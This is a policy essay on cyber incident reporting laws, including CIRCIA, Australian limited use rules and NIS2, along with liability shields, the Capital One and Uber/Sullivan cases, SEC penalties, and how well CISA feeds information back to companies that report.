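Totals also don't show whether the same hospital has failed repeatedly. The nine hospital reports could come from nine hospitals, or five of them could come from the same one. The agency could publish that the nine reports came from five hospitals, which would show that some incidents were repeats at the same hospital without naming it. But a regulator or a legislative committee would still need to know which hospital had the five incidents to do something about it.

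## Can a report be used against the company that made it?

Keeping a report away from journalists and rivals does little for a company if a regulator can fine it for what the report admits, or if customers who are suing can get a copy. Laws deal with this through four protections, which people often lump together as a "safe harbour":

- **Immunity for reporting.** Nobody can sue the company for having sent the report. A supplier, for example, cannot claim that the report broke a confidentiality agreement.
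- **Exclusion from evidence.** Opponents in a lawsuit cannot obtain the report or show it to the court.
- **A use limit on regulators.** A regulator cannot punish the company on the basis of the report alone.
- **No waiver of privilege.** Sending the government a privileged document does not give up the privilege.

Immunity from lawsuits over reporting is probably the least important protection, though it sounds the most generous. Customers sue over the breach, not the report, and CIRCIA's immunity covers only lawsuits based solely on the submission of a report.

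### What three laws give

CIRCIA's protections are in the U.S. Code section *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*. Australia's are in two parallel "limited use" rules. One covers what companies voluntarily tell the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who leads the government's response to major incidents. The other covers the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency that helps victims of cyberattacks. This second rule became law on 29 November 2024, according to the agency's *Limited use obligation is now law* (2024).

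| Protection | CIRCIA | 2015 sharing act | Australia's limited use rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity for reporting | Yes, if the report follows the rule | Yes, if the company follows the act's procedures | No general immunity |
| Exclusion from evidence | Yes, including drafts | No | Yes, in most proceedings against the company, but not in coroners' inquiries or royal commissions |
| Use limit on regulators | Yes, unless the regulator accepts CISA reports in place of its own | Yes, for lawful activity | Yes, but officials may use the information to investigate crimes |
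| No waiver of privilege | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the same exceptions as for evidence |

CIRCIA gives the same protections to mandatory reports, voluntary reports and a company's answers to CISA's initial request for information. The provision does not list answers to a subpoena, so a company that ignores the initial request might not be protected if it later answers a subpoena.

To get the 2015 sharing act's protections, companies must meet conditions such as removing personal information from what they share. Under the U.S. Code, a state may not use a shared indicator to regulate a company's "lawful activity", but this does not rule out action against unlawful activity.

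Australia's rules generally don't protect reports that a company has to make by law. They also stop protecting information once somebody has lawfully made it public, so a company can lose protection for a fact by putting it in a press release.

### A utility with an unpatched server

Suppose a software maker releases a patch for a security flaw in March. An electricity company's IT manager sends an email postponing the patch until autumn, because installing it would take the billing system offline. In June an intruder uses the flaw to copy the bank details of 40,000 customers. The company reports this to CISA and describes the flaw, as CIRCIA would require once its reporting duties are in force. The statute would protect the report but not the facts in it.

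**A customer's lawyer** cannot obtain the report. Apart from the report itself, CIRCIA protects only records the company created "for the sole purpose" of preparing or submitting it. The lawyer can therefore demand the patch log and the manager's email, question the manager under oath, and argue that leaving the flaw open for three months was negligent. The lawyer can win without the report, though it would have shown where to look for evidence.

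**A sector regulator** may not penalise the company using information it obtained "solely" through the report to CISA. It can still inspect the company under its own powers, find the gap in the patch log and fine the company for it. The provision leaves open whether a regulator may choose which company to inspect because of a report, and a company inspected a week after reporting will suspect that the report was the reason. Regulators may also use reports when they write security rules, so the company's admission could help lead to a patching deadline for the whole industry.

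**A prosecutor** has more freedom. CIRCIA lets federal officials use a report to investigate and prosecute an offence "arising out of" the incident, whether or not the intruder committed it. The prosecutor could not show the report to a jury, even at the intruder's trial, but could use it to find server logs and witnesses. Postponing a patch is rarely a crime, so the company faces little risk of prosecution unless somebody deleted the logs or lied to investigators.

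In Australia, whether a report can be used against the company would depend on whom the company told. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Limited Use for the National Cyber Security Coordinator* gives the example of a telecommunications company that briefs the Coordinator and reports separately to its regulators. The limited use rule protects the briefing, even after the Coordinator passes it to other agencies, but not the same facts in the reports to regulators. In certain circumstances, the rule also stops courts from making the Coordinator's staff testify about the briefing. The department says the rule is "not a 'safe harbour'", because regulators can still ask the company for the information directly.

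### The Capital One report

After a breach, the forensic report is often the document a company most wants to keep from its opponents, because in it outside experts explain how the intruder got in and which defences failed. US law usually lets a company withhold documents prepared because of expected litigation, a rule called work-product protection.

In 2019 an intruder stole data on about 100 million customers of the bank Capital One. The bank already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant for help with such incidents. After the breach, it hired a law firm and signed a new agreement under which Mandiant would work at the lawyers' direction and send its report to them first. Customers sued and asked for the report.

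In June 2020 a federal judge in the Eastern District of Virginia upheld an order requiring Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report on its data breach (*In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*). The judge asked whether litigation was a real likelihood when Mandiant did the work, and whether Mandiant would have written essentially the same report anyway. Nobody disputed that litigation was likely. But Capital One's old and new agreements with Mandiant described the same services, and the company could not show that the report would have been substantially different without the prospect of litigation.

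About 50 employees, four regulators and the bank's accountant had received copies of the report. According to Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside Counsel*, the court that first ordered disclosure treated this distribution as a sign that the report served business and regulatory purposes, not necessarily as a waiver of protection.

Capital One objected that the ruling would push companies to hire an unfamiliar security firm during an emergency. The judge replied that companies could also protect a report by giving their existing firm a different task or using a separate team.

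CIRCIA would probably not have changed the result. Mandiant did not write its report solely for a filing with CISA, so the rule on evidence would not cover it. The privilege clause would not help either, because it only preserves protection that a document already has.

### What lawyers tell investigators

Many lawyers responded to the Capital One ruling by asking investigators not to write a report. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One lawyer received written reports in about 75% of cases before the ruling and in at most 25% afterwards.

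Several lawyers said they were unlikely to want a report if the company's security had been extremely poor. As a result, the breaches that other companies could learn the most from may be the least documented.

Legal precautions also affect the investigation. Some lawyers preferred a security firm that had never worked for the victim because this strengthened the claim to privilege. The new firm then had to learn the victim's network during the attack. Lawyers also limited which of the victim's staff could join important discussions. One investigator warned that evidence could disappear while investigators waited for lawyers to pass on their questions.

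Insurers almost never received anything in writing. Lawyers were more willing to talk to the FBI, which accepted updates by phone. One regulator complained that lawyers believe "once you share with one branch of government, you share with all of them".

The researchers acknowledge that interviews cannot show how common a practice is or what causes it. They did not interview companies' own general counsels, and they recruited many lawyers from firms that specialise in breaches. These firms also have a commercial reason to stress privilege, since it keeps them in charge of the response. Several lawyers said they had changed their practice after Capital One, which suggests that legal risk matters too.

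### Does the argument for shields hold?

The usual argument for shields is that fear of liability suppresses reports, that shields remove the fear, and that more reports reduce harm.

The interviews show that fear of lawsuits makes companies write less down, which would make a mandatory report less detailed. They do not show that this fear also stops companies from reporting, because they were mainly about how lawyers run investigations rather than how companies decide whether to report.

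The Australian government had a similar worry. According to HWL Ebsworth's *Australia's Cyber Security Bill 2024*, it meant the limited use rule to counter a decline in the quality, quantity and timeliness of companies' contact with the Australian Signals Directorate. The directorate's *Introduction of legislative change for Limited Use obligation* (2024) adds that feedback during consultation had called for more protection. This is weak evidence that protection increases reporting, since companies have reason to ask for legal protection whether or not they would report more.

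Legal protections probably do not remove companies' fear of reporting. Schwarcz and colleagues argue that CIRCIA does not stop plaintiffs from obtaining the information a company shared. They are right about the underlying records, but the statute does stop plaintiffs from obtaining the report itself. Companies may also lose customers because of the breach, which no law can prevent.

Lawyers may also doubt a protection whose wording seems clear. Australia's rule states that sharing information does not affect a claim of privilege, but whether privilege survives will depend on the circumstances, according to Lander & Rogers' *Intelligence Services and Other Legislation Amendment (Cyber Security) Bill*. Johnson Winter Slattery's *Cyber Security Act 2024* reports that the Law Council of Australia had wanted a way to give the government privileged material in confidence without losing the privilege.

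There is little evidence that these protections lead companies to share more information or share it sooner. The lapses of the 2015 sharing act, described earlier, had no obvious effect on sharing. The Australian Signals Directorate says its "aspiration" is to receive more technical information sooner, but its guidance gives no figures. The directorate could test the rule by publishing how many companies contacted it before and after November 2024, how soon, and how often they included indicators of compromise.

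Whether more reports reduce harm depends on what the agency does with them. Legal protection may help more by improving what reports contain than by increasing their number. One frank report that names the unpatched software is more useful to other electricity companies than ten that say only "unauthorised access", because it lets them check their own servers.

### Do shields make companies careless?

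CIRCIA's shield makes it somewhat harder to sue or fine a company for poor security, but the company is still liable. The electricity company in the example could lose a lawsuit and pay a fine. This answers the main objection to the shield, which is that a company has less reason to patch its servers if it can admit to neglecting them without consequences.

The objection is stronger against broader legal protection. Schwarcz and colleagues propose a privilege for everything a company produces while responding to an incident, including the forensic report. The privilege would still apply if the company shared this material with insurers and regulators. They accept that this alone would make careless companies harder to hold to account, so they would combine it with wider reporting duties or a separate system for preserving server logs and other raw evidence, which a company would have to hand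 over in a lawsuit.

The payment card industry already does something similar. Its rules require a certified investigator to examine breaches involving card data and share the findings with the industry's standards council. The exchange seems fair, but customers who sue would need an expert to interpret raw logs. The researchers suggest software that turns such evidence into a partly automated report.

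Whether a shield does more good than harm depends on how many reports it adds and how much it weakens security, and neither seems to have been measured well. In an invented example, 1,000 attacks succeed each year and victims report 200 of them. A shield raises the number of reports to 300. If one in ten of the extra reports leads to a warning that prevents two attacks, the shield prevents 20 attacks. But if it also makes companies slightly more careless and 2% more attacks succeed, the 20 additional attacks cancel the gain.

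Schwarcz and colleagues note that most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit. This weakens the arguments both for and against a shield, because it would remove only a small deterrent and a small risk. It would help to compare breach rates, security spending and reports before and after a shield took effect.

### Should the recipient also be the regulator?

Another way to reduce the fear is to have companies report to a body that cannot punish them for the incident, as pilots do when they write to NASA. The Australian Signals Directorate tells companies that it "is not a regulator" and passes on mandatory reports made through its website only with the company's consent. Under DORA, by contrast, a bank reports to its own supervisor. CISA falls in between, because under CIRCIA it would enforce the duty to report but not a general security standard.

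Telling the Australian directorate about an incident does not satisfy a duty to report it to a regulator, so companies may have to report the same incident twice. CIRCIA tries to avoid such duplication, but its limit on how reports can be used no longer applies once a regulator expressly lets companies meet its reporting duty through CISA. Industry wants both a single report and this protection, but under CIRCIA a single report would weaken the protection.

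A regulator can also get information because it has power over a company. One lawyer in the interviews always complied with requests from the SEC because the client had to deal with it on other matters. A state insurance regulator could usually get the facts by threatening an insurer's licence. Many lawyers saw less point in cooperating with the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, because they thought it either lacked the staff to bring a case or punished companies regardless of how much they had cooperated.

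A sensible division would send the technical account to an agency that does not regulate the company, and send the regulator a short notice with the company's name, the date and the affected services. The regulator could then investigate with its own powers. But the technical agency might learn that a water company had ignored the same dangerous flaw at six plants and be unable to tell the regulator. The law would need an exception for such cases, possibly modeled on the CIRCIA provision that lets federal agencies use reports to respond to a specific threat of death or serious injury.

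## What happens to those who conceal an incident or fail to report it?

Legal protections make reporting less risky, but a company may still be better off keeping quiet. That depends on the penalties for not reporting and the chance of being found out.

### What the laws threaten

Under CIRCIA, CISA first sends a request for information to a company that fails to report an incident. The company risks punishment only if it ignores both this request and the subpoena that follows, in which case a court can hold it in contempt. The law sets no fine for failing to report, so a company loses little by waiting for CISA's first request and then answering it.

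Government contractors face a greater risk than other companies. Balonis told Infosecurity Magazine that their cases could also go to the officials who decide whether a company remains eligible for federal contracts. A supplier that sells mostly to the Pentagon might not survive losing that eligibility. Sayegh thinks the Justice Department might also make an example of a few companies to deter others, although he considers the penalties still unclear.

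Other laws punish the failure to report itself. NIS2 requires EU countries to set maximum fines that rise with a company's worldwide turnover, and the SEC can seek civil penalties for late or misleading disclosure. The harshest sanctions come from general criminal law, which applies mainly to people who lie to the government or obstruct it.

| Conduct | Law | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting to CISA | CIRCIA, once its duties apply | Subpoena, then possible contempt of court |
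| Not reporting a significant incident | NIS2 | Fine, with a maximum that depends on turnover |
| Telling the SEC late | Rules for stock exchanges and clearing houses | Civil penalty ($10 million in one case) |
| Misleading investors about a breach | Securities law | Civil penalty ($990,000 to $4 million in four cases) |
| Obstructing a federal agency's proceeding | Criminal law | Up to five years in prison |
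| Concealing somebody else's felony | Criminal law | Up to three years in prison |

Knowingly lying to a federal agency is also a crime, so a company that sends CISA a false report could be prosecuted, while one that sends nothing gets a letter. Lying is worse than silence, but the difference in consequences gives a company with something to hide a reason not to report at all.

### Uber's $100,000 bug bounty

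The best-known concealment case began in 2014, when a hacker found a login key for Uber's cloud storage in public code on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The hacker used the key to download information about tens of thousands of drivers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating Uber's data security.

In April 2015 Uber hired Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, as its chief security officer. A month later the FTC demanded details of any other unauthorised access to users' personal information. Sullivan supervised Uber's answers and testified to the FTC under oath on 4 November 2016, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*.

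Ten days later, hackers emailed him. They had got into Uber's private GitHub account, found the same kind of key and downloaded records on about 57 million users, along with some 600,000 driving licence numbers. They wanted money to delete the data.

Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out". In December Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards outside researchers for finding security flaws. In return, the hackers signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the theft as research and falsely stated that they had taken no data. They first signed with pseudonyms, then signed again with their real names after Uber traced them in January 2017.

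According to the appeal court's opinion in *USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), Sullivan told Uber's chief executive about the agreement but did not tell the company's general counsel. He also approved statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it was not.

The secret lasted about a year. In autumn 2017 Sullivan told a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, that the hackers had not downloaded anything. Khosrowshahi learned the truth, fired him and disclosed the breach. The FTC then withdrew its acceptance of a settlement with Uber and prepared a stricter one. Uber paid $148 million to settle with the 50 states and avoided federal prosecution by agreeing to help prosecutors convict Sullivan, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Uber Settles 2016 Hacking Case With DoJ* explains.

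After the cover-up, the hackers broke into another company, Lynda.com, and tried to ransom its data too. A prompt report from Uber might not have prevented this, because the company took weeks to identify the hackers, but the FBI would at least have been looking for them.

### What the jury convicted him of

In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of two felonies: obstructing a proceeding before a federal agency and misprision of a felony. Neither conviction was for failing to report a breach. For obstruction, prosecutors had to prove that Sullivan knew about a pending FTC proceeding and intentionally and corruptly tried to obstruct it. Misprision means knowing that someone has committed a felony, in this case the hackers' break-in, and concealing it. The Justice Department describes misprision as requiring "affirmative steps" to conceal the crime, so silence alone would not have been enough.

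The obstruction charge depended on the regulator's open investigation of Uber. Without that investigation, prosecutors would have had only the misprision charge, which relied on the payment and the false agreement.

In May 2023 a judge sentenced Joe Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, to three years' probation and 200 hours of community service for covering up a data breach. Prosecutors had asked for 15 months in prison, according to SecurityWeek's *Former Uber CSO Joe Sullivan Avoids Prison Time Over Data Breach Cover-Up*. The Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation* also reports a $50,000 fine. The judge warned that he would send the next such defendant to prison, even one with "the character of Pope Francis", as quoted in the government's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Sauer, Duva and Laing, 2026).

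Sullivan lost his appeal in March 2025. He had argued that the non-disclosure agreement retroactively authorised the hackers' access, so there was no felony to conceal. The court held that the hackers needed permission when they got in. McKeown points out that if permission could be retroactive, hackers could steal data and then demand immunity along with the ransom. A company could also withdraw its permission from an honest researcher the day after the research.

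Sullivan's other main argument, which matters more to employees in his position, was that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything and that the judge should have instructed the jury to consider this. The court did not decide whether he was right. Uber admittedly had a duty to disclose, and the court was certain that any jury that found Sullivan had withheld the information would also have found that he caused Uber to break that duty. The law is therefore still unsettled for an employee who keeps quiet and does nothing else.

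The government also conceded during the appeal that obstruction requires a link, or "nexus", between the defendant's conduct and the agency's proceeding. Sauer and colleagues expect that judges may explain this to juries more explicitly in future. The appeal court refused a rehearing in November 2025, and the Supreme Court rejected Sullivan's petition in its *Order List* (2026) of 29 June.

### Penalties for late notice and misleading filings

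A company can pay a large penalty for failing to report an incident promptly, even if it did not try to hide it. In April 2021 an outside party warned Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, that attackers might have used an unknown flaw to get into its network. ICE immediately found malicious code on a remote-access device, but its staff did not tell legal and compliance officials at its subsidiaries for several days. Those subsidiaries had to contact the SEC at once unless they could immediately conclude that the intrusion had little or no effect. They took four days to reach that conclusion.

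In May 2024 ICE agreed to pay $10 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings (SEC, 2024). Two commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, called the penalty "disproportionately large" for an intrusion that turned out to be minor (TheCorporateCounsel.net, *Enforcement*, 2024). The SEC's enforcement director defended the penalty, saying that four days can be "an eternity" and that several of the subsidiaries had broken SEC rules before.

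Both sides have a point, since the harm was small and the $10 million penalty was also small for a company of ICE's size. ICE had net revenue of $2.3 billion in the first quarter of 2024, according to The Record's *SEC slaps $10 million penalty on owner of NY Stock Exchange*, so on average it took in $10 million in less than ten hours.

In October 2024 the SEC penalised four technology companies for playing down intrusions related to SolarWinds. Unisys paid $4 million, Avaya $1 million, Check Point $995,000 and Mimecast $990,000 (Paganini, 2024, *SEC fined 4 companies for misleading disclosures*). The total, about $7 million, was less than ICE paid for a four-day delay in reporting.

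Unisys and Check Point described a breach to investors as a general or hypothetical risk when they already knew of a real one. Avaya and Mimecast disclosed their breaches but left out details that the SEC thought investors needed. The charges alleged negligence, so the SEC did not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive (Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*). The cases did not rely on the four-day filing rule, which took effect after the conduct in question (Husch Blackwell's *SEC Charges Public Companies with Misleading Cyber Disclosures* (2024)).

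Peirce and Uyeda dissented here too and called the cases "a hindsight review", according to Perkins Coie's *Dissenting Commissioners’ Statement in SEC Cyber Disclosure Enforcement Actions May Forecast Change*. Their objection is fair when a company honestly misjudged a new kind of attack, but it is less convincing for Unisys and Check Point, which knew at the time that somebody had broken in.

The SEC also sued SolarWinds itself. A federal court dismissed most of the claims in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in 2025. Latham & Watkins (2025), the law firm that defended SolarWinds, accuses the SEC of claiming power over companies' security by treating security measures as "accounting controls". After that outcome, the SEC will probably find it easier to punish a company for misleading investors than for protecting its network badly.

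### The arithmetic of concealment

Economists estimate how strongly a penalty deters by multiplying it by the chance of detection. A $10 million fine with a 10% chance of detection is an expected penalty of $1 million.

Suppose a company expects reporting a breach to cost it $3 million in lawsuits and lost customers. If it conceals the breach and somebody finds out, it still loses the $3 million and also pays a $10 million fine. With a 10% chance of detection, concealment costs $1.3 million on average, so a company that cares only about money will conceal the breach.

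| Fine | Chance of detection | Average cost of concealing | Cost of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10% | $1.3 million | $3 million |
| $20 million | 10% | $2.3 million | $3 million |
| $10 million | 25% | $3.25 million | $3 million |
| None | 25% | $0.75 million | $3 million |

Doubling the fine does not change the company's decision, but raising the chance of detection to 25% does. At a 10% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $27 million to change it. The last row resembles CIRCIA, which sets no fine for failing to report. Without a fine, concealment costs less on average unless detection is certain, although a real company would also have to consider losing CIRCIA's legal protections or its government contracts.

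A concealed breach can be exposed even if the regulator doesn't find it. Suppose the regulator has a 10% chance of finding it. Ten employees know about the breach, and each has a 1% chance of telling somebody outside the company, so the chance that at least one does is about 10%. There is also a 5% chance that a customer traces stolen data back to the company, and a 5% chance that the attacker reveals the theft. If these chances are independent, the breach has about a 27% chance of being exposed, which in this example is enough to make reporting cheaper than concealment.

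Employees are probably the easiest to influence among those who might reveal a concealed incident. A law can protect them from dismissal or give them a share of the fine. Attackers can report a victim without any encouragement, as one gang did when it reported MeridianLink to the SEC. Police who seize a gang's servers may also find a list of its victims, as the FBI did with Hive.

Reports from other victims also help regulators find concealed incidents. SEC staff contacted ICE before ICE contacted them, while checking reports of similar vulnerabilities, and the October 2024 cases grew out of an investigation of companies that the SolarWinds compromise might have affected. A company is therefore more likely to get caught if it was one of many victims. Uber's breach was harder to discover from outside and came to light only after the company changed its management.

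The model is limited because nobody seems to know the real chance of detection, and managers do not simply compare averages. An executive may fear prison far more than the odds justify, or ignore a fine that would be imposed after they have left. The SEC penalised ICE three years after the intrusion, and Sullivan was convicted nearly six years after the payment.

Heavy penalties for late reporting can also discourage companies from reporting at all. If a company that reports a week late pays as much as one that never reports, it has no reason to come forward once it has missed the deadline. A law could avoid this by sharply reducing the penalty for companies that report late but before anyone asks. Prosecutors did something similar when they chose not to prosecute Uber, whose new management had itself disclosed the breach.

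### Should security officers be personally liable?

Personal liability punishes the people who decided to hide a breach, while a fine falls on shareholders, who usually had no say in the decision. Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, was probably the first security executive to face criminal charges over the handling of a breach, and his case divided security professionals, according to Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023).

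Critics worry that security officers will protect themselves first, by no longer writing down weaknesses, bringing in their own lawyers during an attack, or reporting every trivial event. Latham & Watkins says that the SEC searched the everyday messages of SolarWinds' IT staff and treated discussions of risk as admissions of fraud, and that this made security staff elsewhere fearful. The firm had a client to defend, but the worry is plausible because breach lawyers already discourage written reports for a similar reason. If engineers are afraid to mention an unpatched server in an email, breaches become more likely.

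Sullivan did far more than make a difficult judgement. He helped draft a false agreement, approved false statements to a regulator and misled his chief executive. At sentencing, the judge rejected the idea that the case "had to do with judgment calls". His conduct was very different from that of a security officer who tells the general counsel about a breach and answers investigators truthfully.

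That answers the objection to the Sullivan prosecution but not to the SolarWinds suit, where ordinary internal messages became evidence. Personal criminal liability is easiest to justify when it requires deliberate deception, because an honest officer can then avoid it without putting less in writing.

Uber's chief executive at the time knew about the agreement with the hackers, and the company escaped prosecution by helping to convict its security chief. A board could conclude from this that it can let the security officer decide whether to report an incident and blame that person later. A reporting law could instead require a senior executive to sign any decision not to report, and protect a security officer who had advised in writing that the incident be reported. Officers would then have a reason to keep records, but also to recommend reporting almost everything, so the executive would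 need to be willing to overrule them.

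## Do governments give reporters useful information back?

A company that reports an attack and never hears from the agency again will probably treat its next report as paperwork. MeriTalk reported that in November 2026 Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told companies that "one organization's detection is another's protection". Other organisations gain a lot from the sharing he described, but the one that sent the report gets nothing in particular.

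### What an agency can send back

Suppose a water utility reports that an intruder got in through a remote-access device and created an administrator account. An agency that has seen the same intruder elsewhere can tell the utility where else on its network to look. This help is useful only if it arrives while the utility's staff are still searching and tells them something their own security firm doesn't know.

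The agency can also warn the organisations most likely to be attacked next, such as other utilities with the same device. A useful warning would name the device, describe the suspicious account and explain how to remove that account. The warning only helps if the recipient can act on it, and a small utility may have nobody who can read the device's logs.

A general alert, usually on a public website, reaches organisations that the agency doesn't know are vulnerable. But attackers can read it too, and a large bank may already have the same information from a security vendor.

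Governments don't need to publish trend statistics quickly for them to be useful. If a year of reports shows that 30% of break-ins at water utilities began with remote-access devices, a utility can use that figure to justify replacing its own devices.

Of these, only the direct help depends on the utility having reported. It would still get the alerts and statistics if it hadn't reported, and it might get the warnings too.

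### Which laws require a reply

Article 23 of NIS2 (European Union, 2022) requires the national response team or authority to answer a company "where possible within 24 hours" of receiving its early warning. The answer must include initial feedback and, if the company asks, advice on limiting the damage. The response team must also provide technical support on request. If the incident seems to be a crime, the company must also get guidance on reporting it to the police.

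A company that takes the full 24 hours to send its early warning might get its answer 48 hours after noticing the attack. The time for the reply starts when the warning is received, so a company that wants help sooner can file sooner. However, an early warning contains few facts, so the first answer may not be very specific, and the phrase "where possible" allows an understaffed team to answer late.

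DORA's equivalent, in the European Union's *Supervisory feedback* (2022), is weaker. A financial supervisor must acknowledge every report, but only "may, where feasible" add feedback, such as anonymised information about similar threats. A bank that files all three reports on an incident is therefore guaranteed only an acknowledgement of each, though it may also be able to get technical help from the national response team.

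CIRCIA's provisions on sharing information from incident reports don't require CISA to reply to the company that reported. Under the U.S. Code, the agency must review each report immediately and, if it is connected to an ongoing threat, quickly send anonymised indicators and defensive measures to "appropriate stakeholders". Another section requires it to publish anonymised findings every quarter and brief congressional leaders every month. CISA must also give companies a way to tell it how it could improve the way it receives reports and supports them.

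The monthly briefings could still help, because they must summarise the known uses of the reports. If CISA put that summary in the unclassified part and published it, companies could see whether their reports had led to any warnings. The briefings must begin within 60 days of the final rule taking effect.

### The rise and fall of automated sharing

The best-documented example of US government feedback is Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that CISA created in 2016. AIS passes indicators of compromise directly between participants' computers, under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It carries indicators rather than incident reports, but as with incident reporting, the basic problem is giving participants information they can use.

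The figures below come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), which relied on CISA's data.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
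| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of participants halved in 2021, but the number of indicators fell by only 18%. In 2022 participation fell slightly and the indicators almost disappeared. The number of indicators doesn't follow the number of participants because a few participants supply nearly all of them. Most of the 2022 drop came from one federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators. The agency stopped because of unspecified security concerns about transferring its data, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*.

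The recovery in 2024 was just as narrow, because a single security platform that joined that March supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants and 83% of the one for federal agencies. Without it, the total would have been about 1.5 million indicators. CISA calculates the total by adding the collections together, so an indicator that appears in both probably counts twice.

The peak figure of 12 million indicators in 2020 is uncertain, though lawyers have since quoted it in accounts of the 2015 sharing act. Inspectors tried to confirm it for the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) but couldn't. CISA's staff had no direct access to the databases and had to ask a contractor to run the query, and the documents they supplied were incomplete and contradicted one another.

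The inspectors also asked participants whether the indicators were useful. In the 2022 review, eight organisations, three of them federal, said that most indicators came with too little context to act on. Some indicators pointed to harmless addresses. For the 2025 review, the inspectors approached 135 participants, but only ten replied, all private. Those ten found the service useful and effective, but organisations that had stopped paying attention to AIS had little reason to answer.

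These small samples are the closest thing to a satisfaction survey in the US evidence. They cover a data feed rather than the replies victims got after reporting an incident. Comparable evidence from the EU, the UK or Australia is even harder to find.

CISA spends about $1 million a month on AIS, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. The cost per organisation reached is lower, because some participants pass the indicators on to their own members or customers.

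### Warnings before the ransom note

CISA has a better record with targeted warnings. A ransomware gang usually needs some time between breaking into a network and encrypting it. Through its Pre-Ransomware Notification Initiative, CISA takes tips about early ransomware activity and tries to warn the organisation at risk before the encryption starts.

David Stern, who worked on CISA's pre-ransomware notification programme, described it on a webcast in August 2025. According to DeGrazia, in *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You*, the agency can warn a victim in less than an hour and usually does on the day it gets the tip. Attackers can take control of a network within eight or nine minutes of getting in, so even a fast warning may come too late to prevent that, but it can still arrive before they encrypt anything.

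All the published counts come from CISA:

- The agency had warned more than 60 organisations between January and late March 2023, according to CISA's *JCDC Cultivates Pre-Ransomware Notification Capability* (2023).
- It sent more than 1,200 warnings in the whole of 2023, the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported. The recipients included more than 150 healthcare organisations and more than 100 school districts.
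- It sent 2,131 in 2024, according to a newsletter item quoted in the forum post *Saw this in the Risky Biz newsletter today*, which brought the total to 3,368.
- By August 2025 the total had passed 4,300.

CISA estimates that these warnings may have prevented $9 billion in economic damage, or about $2.1 million per warning. DeGrazia's account gives no method for the estimate. Some recipients would have stopped the attack themselves, and others will have ignored the warning or read it too late. If half the recipients would otherwise have lost their data, and half of those acted in time, the prevented attacks would have needed to cause an average of $8.4 million in damage each to total $9 billion. That is possible for a hospital chain but seems high for a school district.

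A better estimate would compare organisations that CISA reached quickly with those it couldn't reach in time. The comparison would be imperfect, because organisations that are hard to contact probably have weaker security too, but it would at least show how often attackers encrypt an organisation's data when CISA's warning doesn't get through.

Reaching the right person is also difficult. Stern said that some organisations suspect a scam when a stranger phones to say that criminals are in their network. He advised companies to get to know their regional CISA adviser and to keep the contact details in their website's registration record current.

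However, the programme does not show that incident reporting works. Its tips come from security researchers, infrastructure providers and threat intelligence companies, according to CISA's *Cybersecurity Insurance and Data Analysis Working Group Re-Envisioned*. These sources can see an attack on somebody else's network before the victim does. Victims have up to 72 hours to report after they realise what has happened, so their reports will usually come too late to save them, though they might help CISA recognise the same gang's next attack.

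### Why useful details get lost

Some of the context is lost because it is classified. When CISA takes an indicator from a classified source, its analysts remove the sensitive parts and release the rest. The background may stay classified, according to the 2022 inspection. A power company could then receive a server address without learning who uses it, how, or whether it still matters.

Giving more people security clearances hasn't solved this. Nearly 2,000 people in private companies held active clearances through the Department of Homeland Security's programmes in 2024. But CISA shared no classified indicators that year, after sharing 2,315 in 2023, because it had decided that sharing them wasn't worth the cost in technology and staff.

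Agencies also withhold information to avoid jeopardising their own operations, and some share only within the government or their own sector. According to Mondaq's summary of a joint report by several inspectors general, AIS puts everything into one feed, so an agency can't use it to reach only hospitals.

The single feed also causes problems for recipients. In 2024 the public collection grew by about 13,500 entries a day. If one in a thousand pointed to a harmless address, a company that automatically blocked them all would block about 14 harmless addresses every day. CISA now adds a score that shows whether other sources support an indicator, so companies can ignore the doubtful ones. Participants told the agency they were less troubled by the volume than by the difficulty of finding indicators relevant to their own sector.

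More detail is lost because CIRCIA requires CISA to hide the victim's identity when it shares information from a report with infrastructure operators or the public. Even without a name, other details can identify the company, as they can in published statistics. Other water utilities need to know about the remote-access device, but not the victim's region or size. CISA could ask each victim which details would identify it. This would be quicker than having a cautious official guess and delete too much.

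### CISA's capacity to answer

Even when a government has the right information, it needs staff to write the reply or make the phone call. Staff shortages were already holding back AIS before the recent cuts. In 2018, CISA lost the dashboard that counted its indicators because it had too few people to run it, and in August 2021 it lost two contractor posts when the money ran out. It stopped promoting the service in May 2022 without giving a reason, and one major organisation discovered AIS only through its own research.

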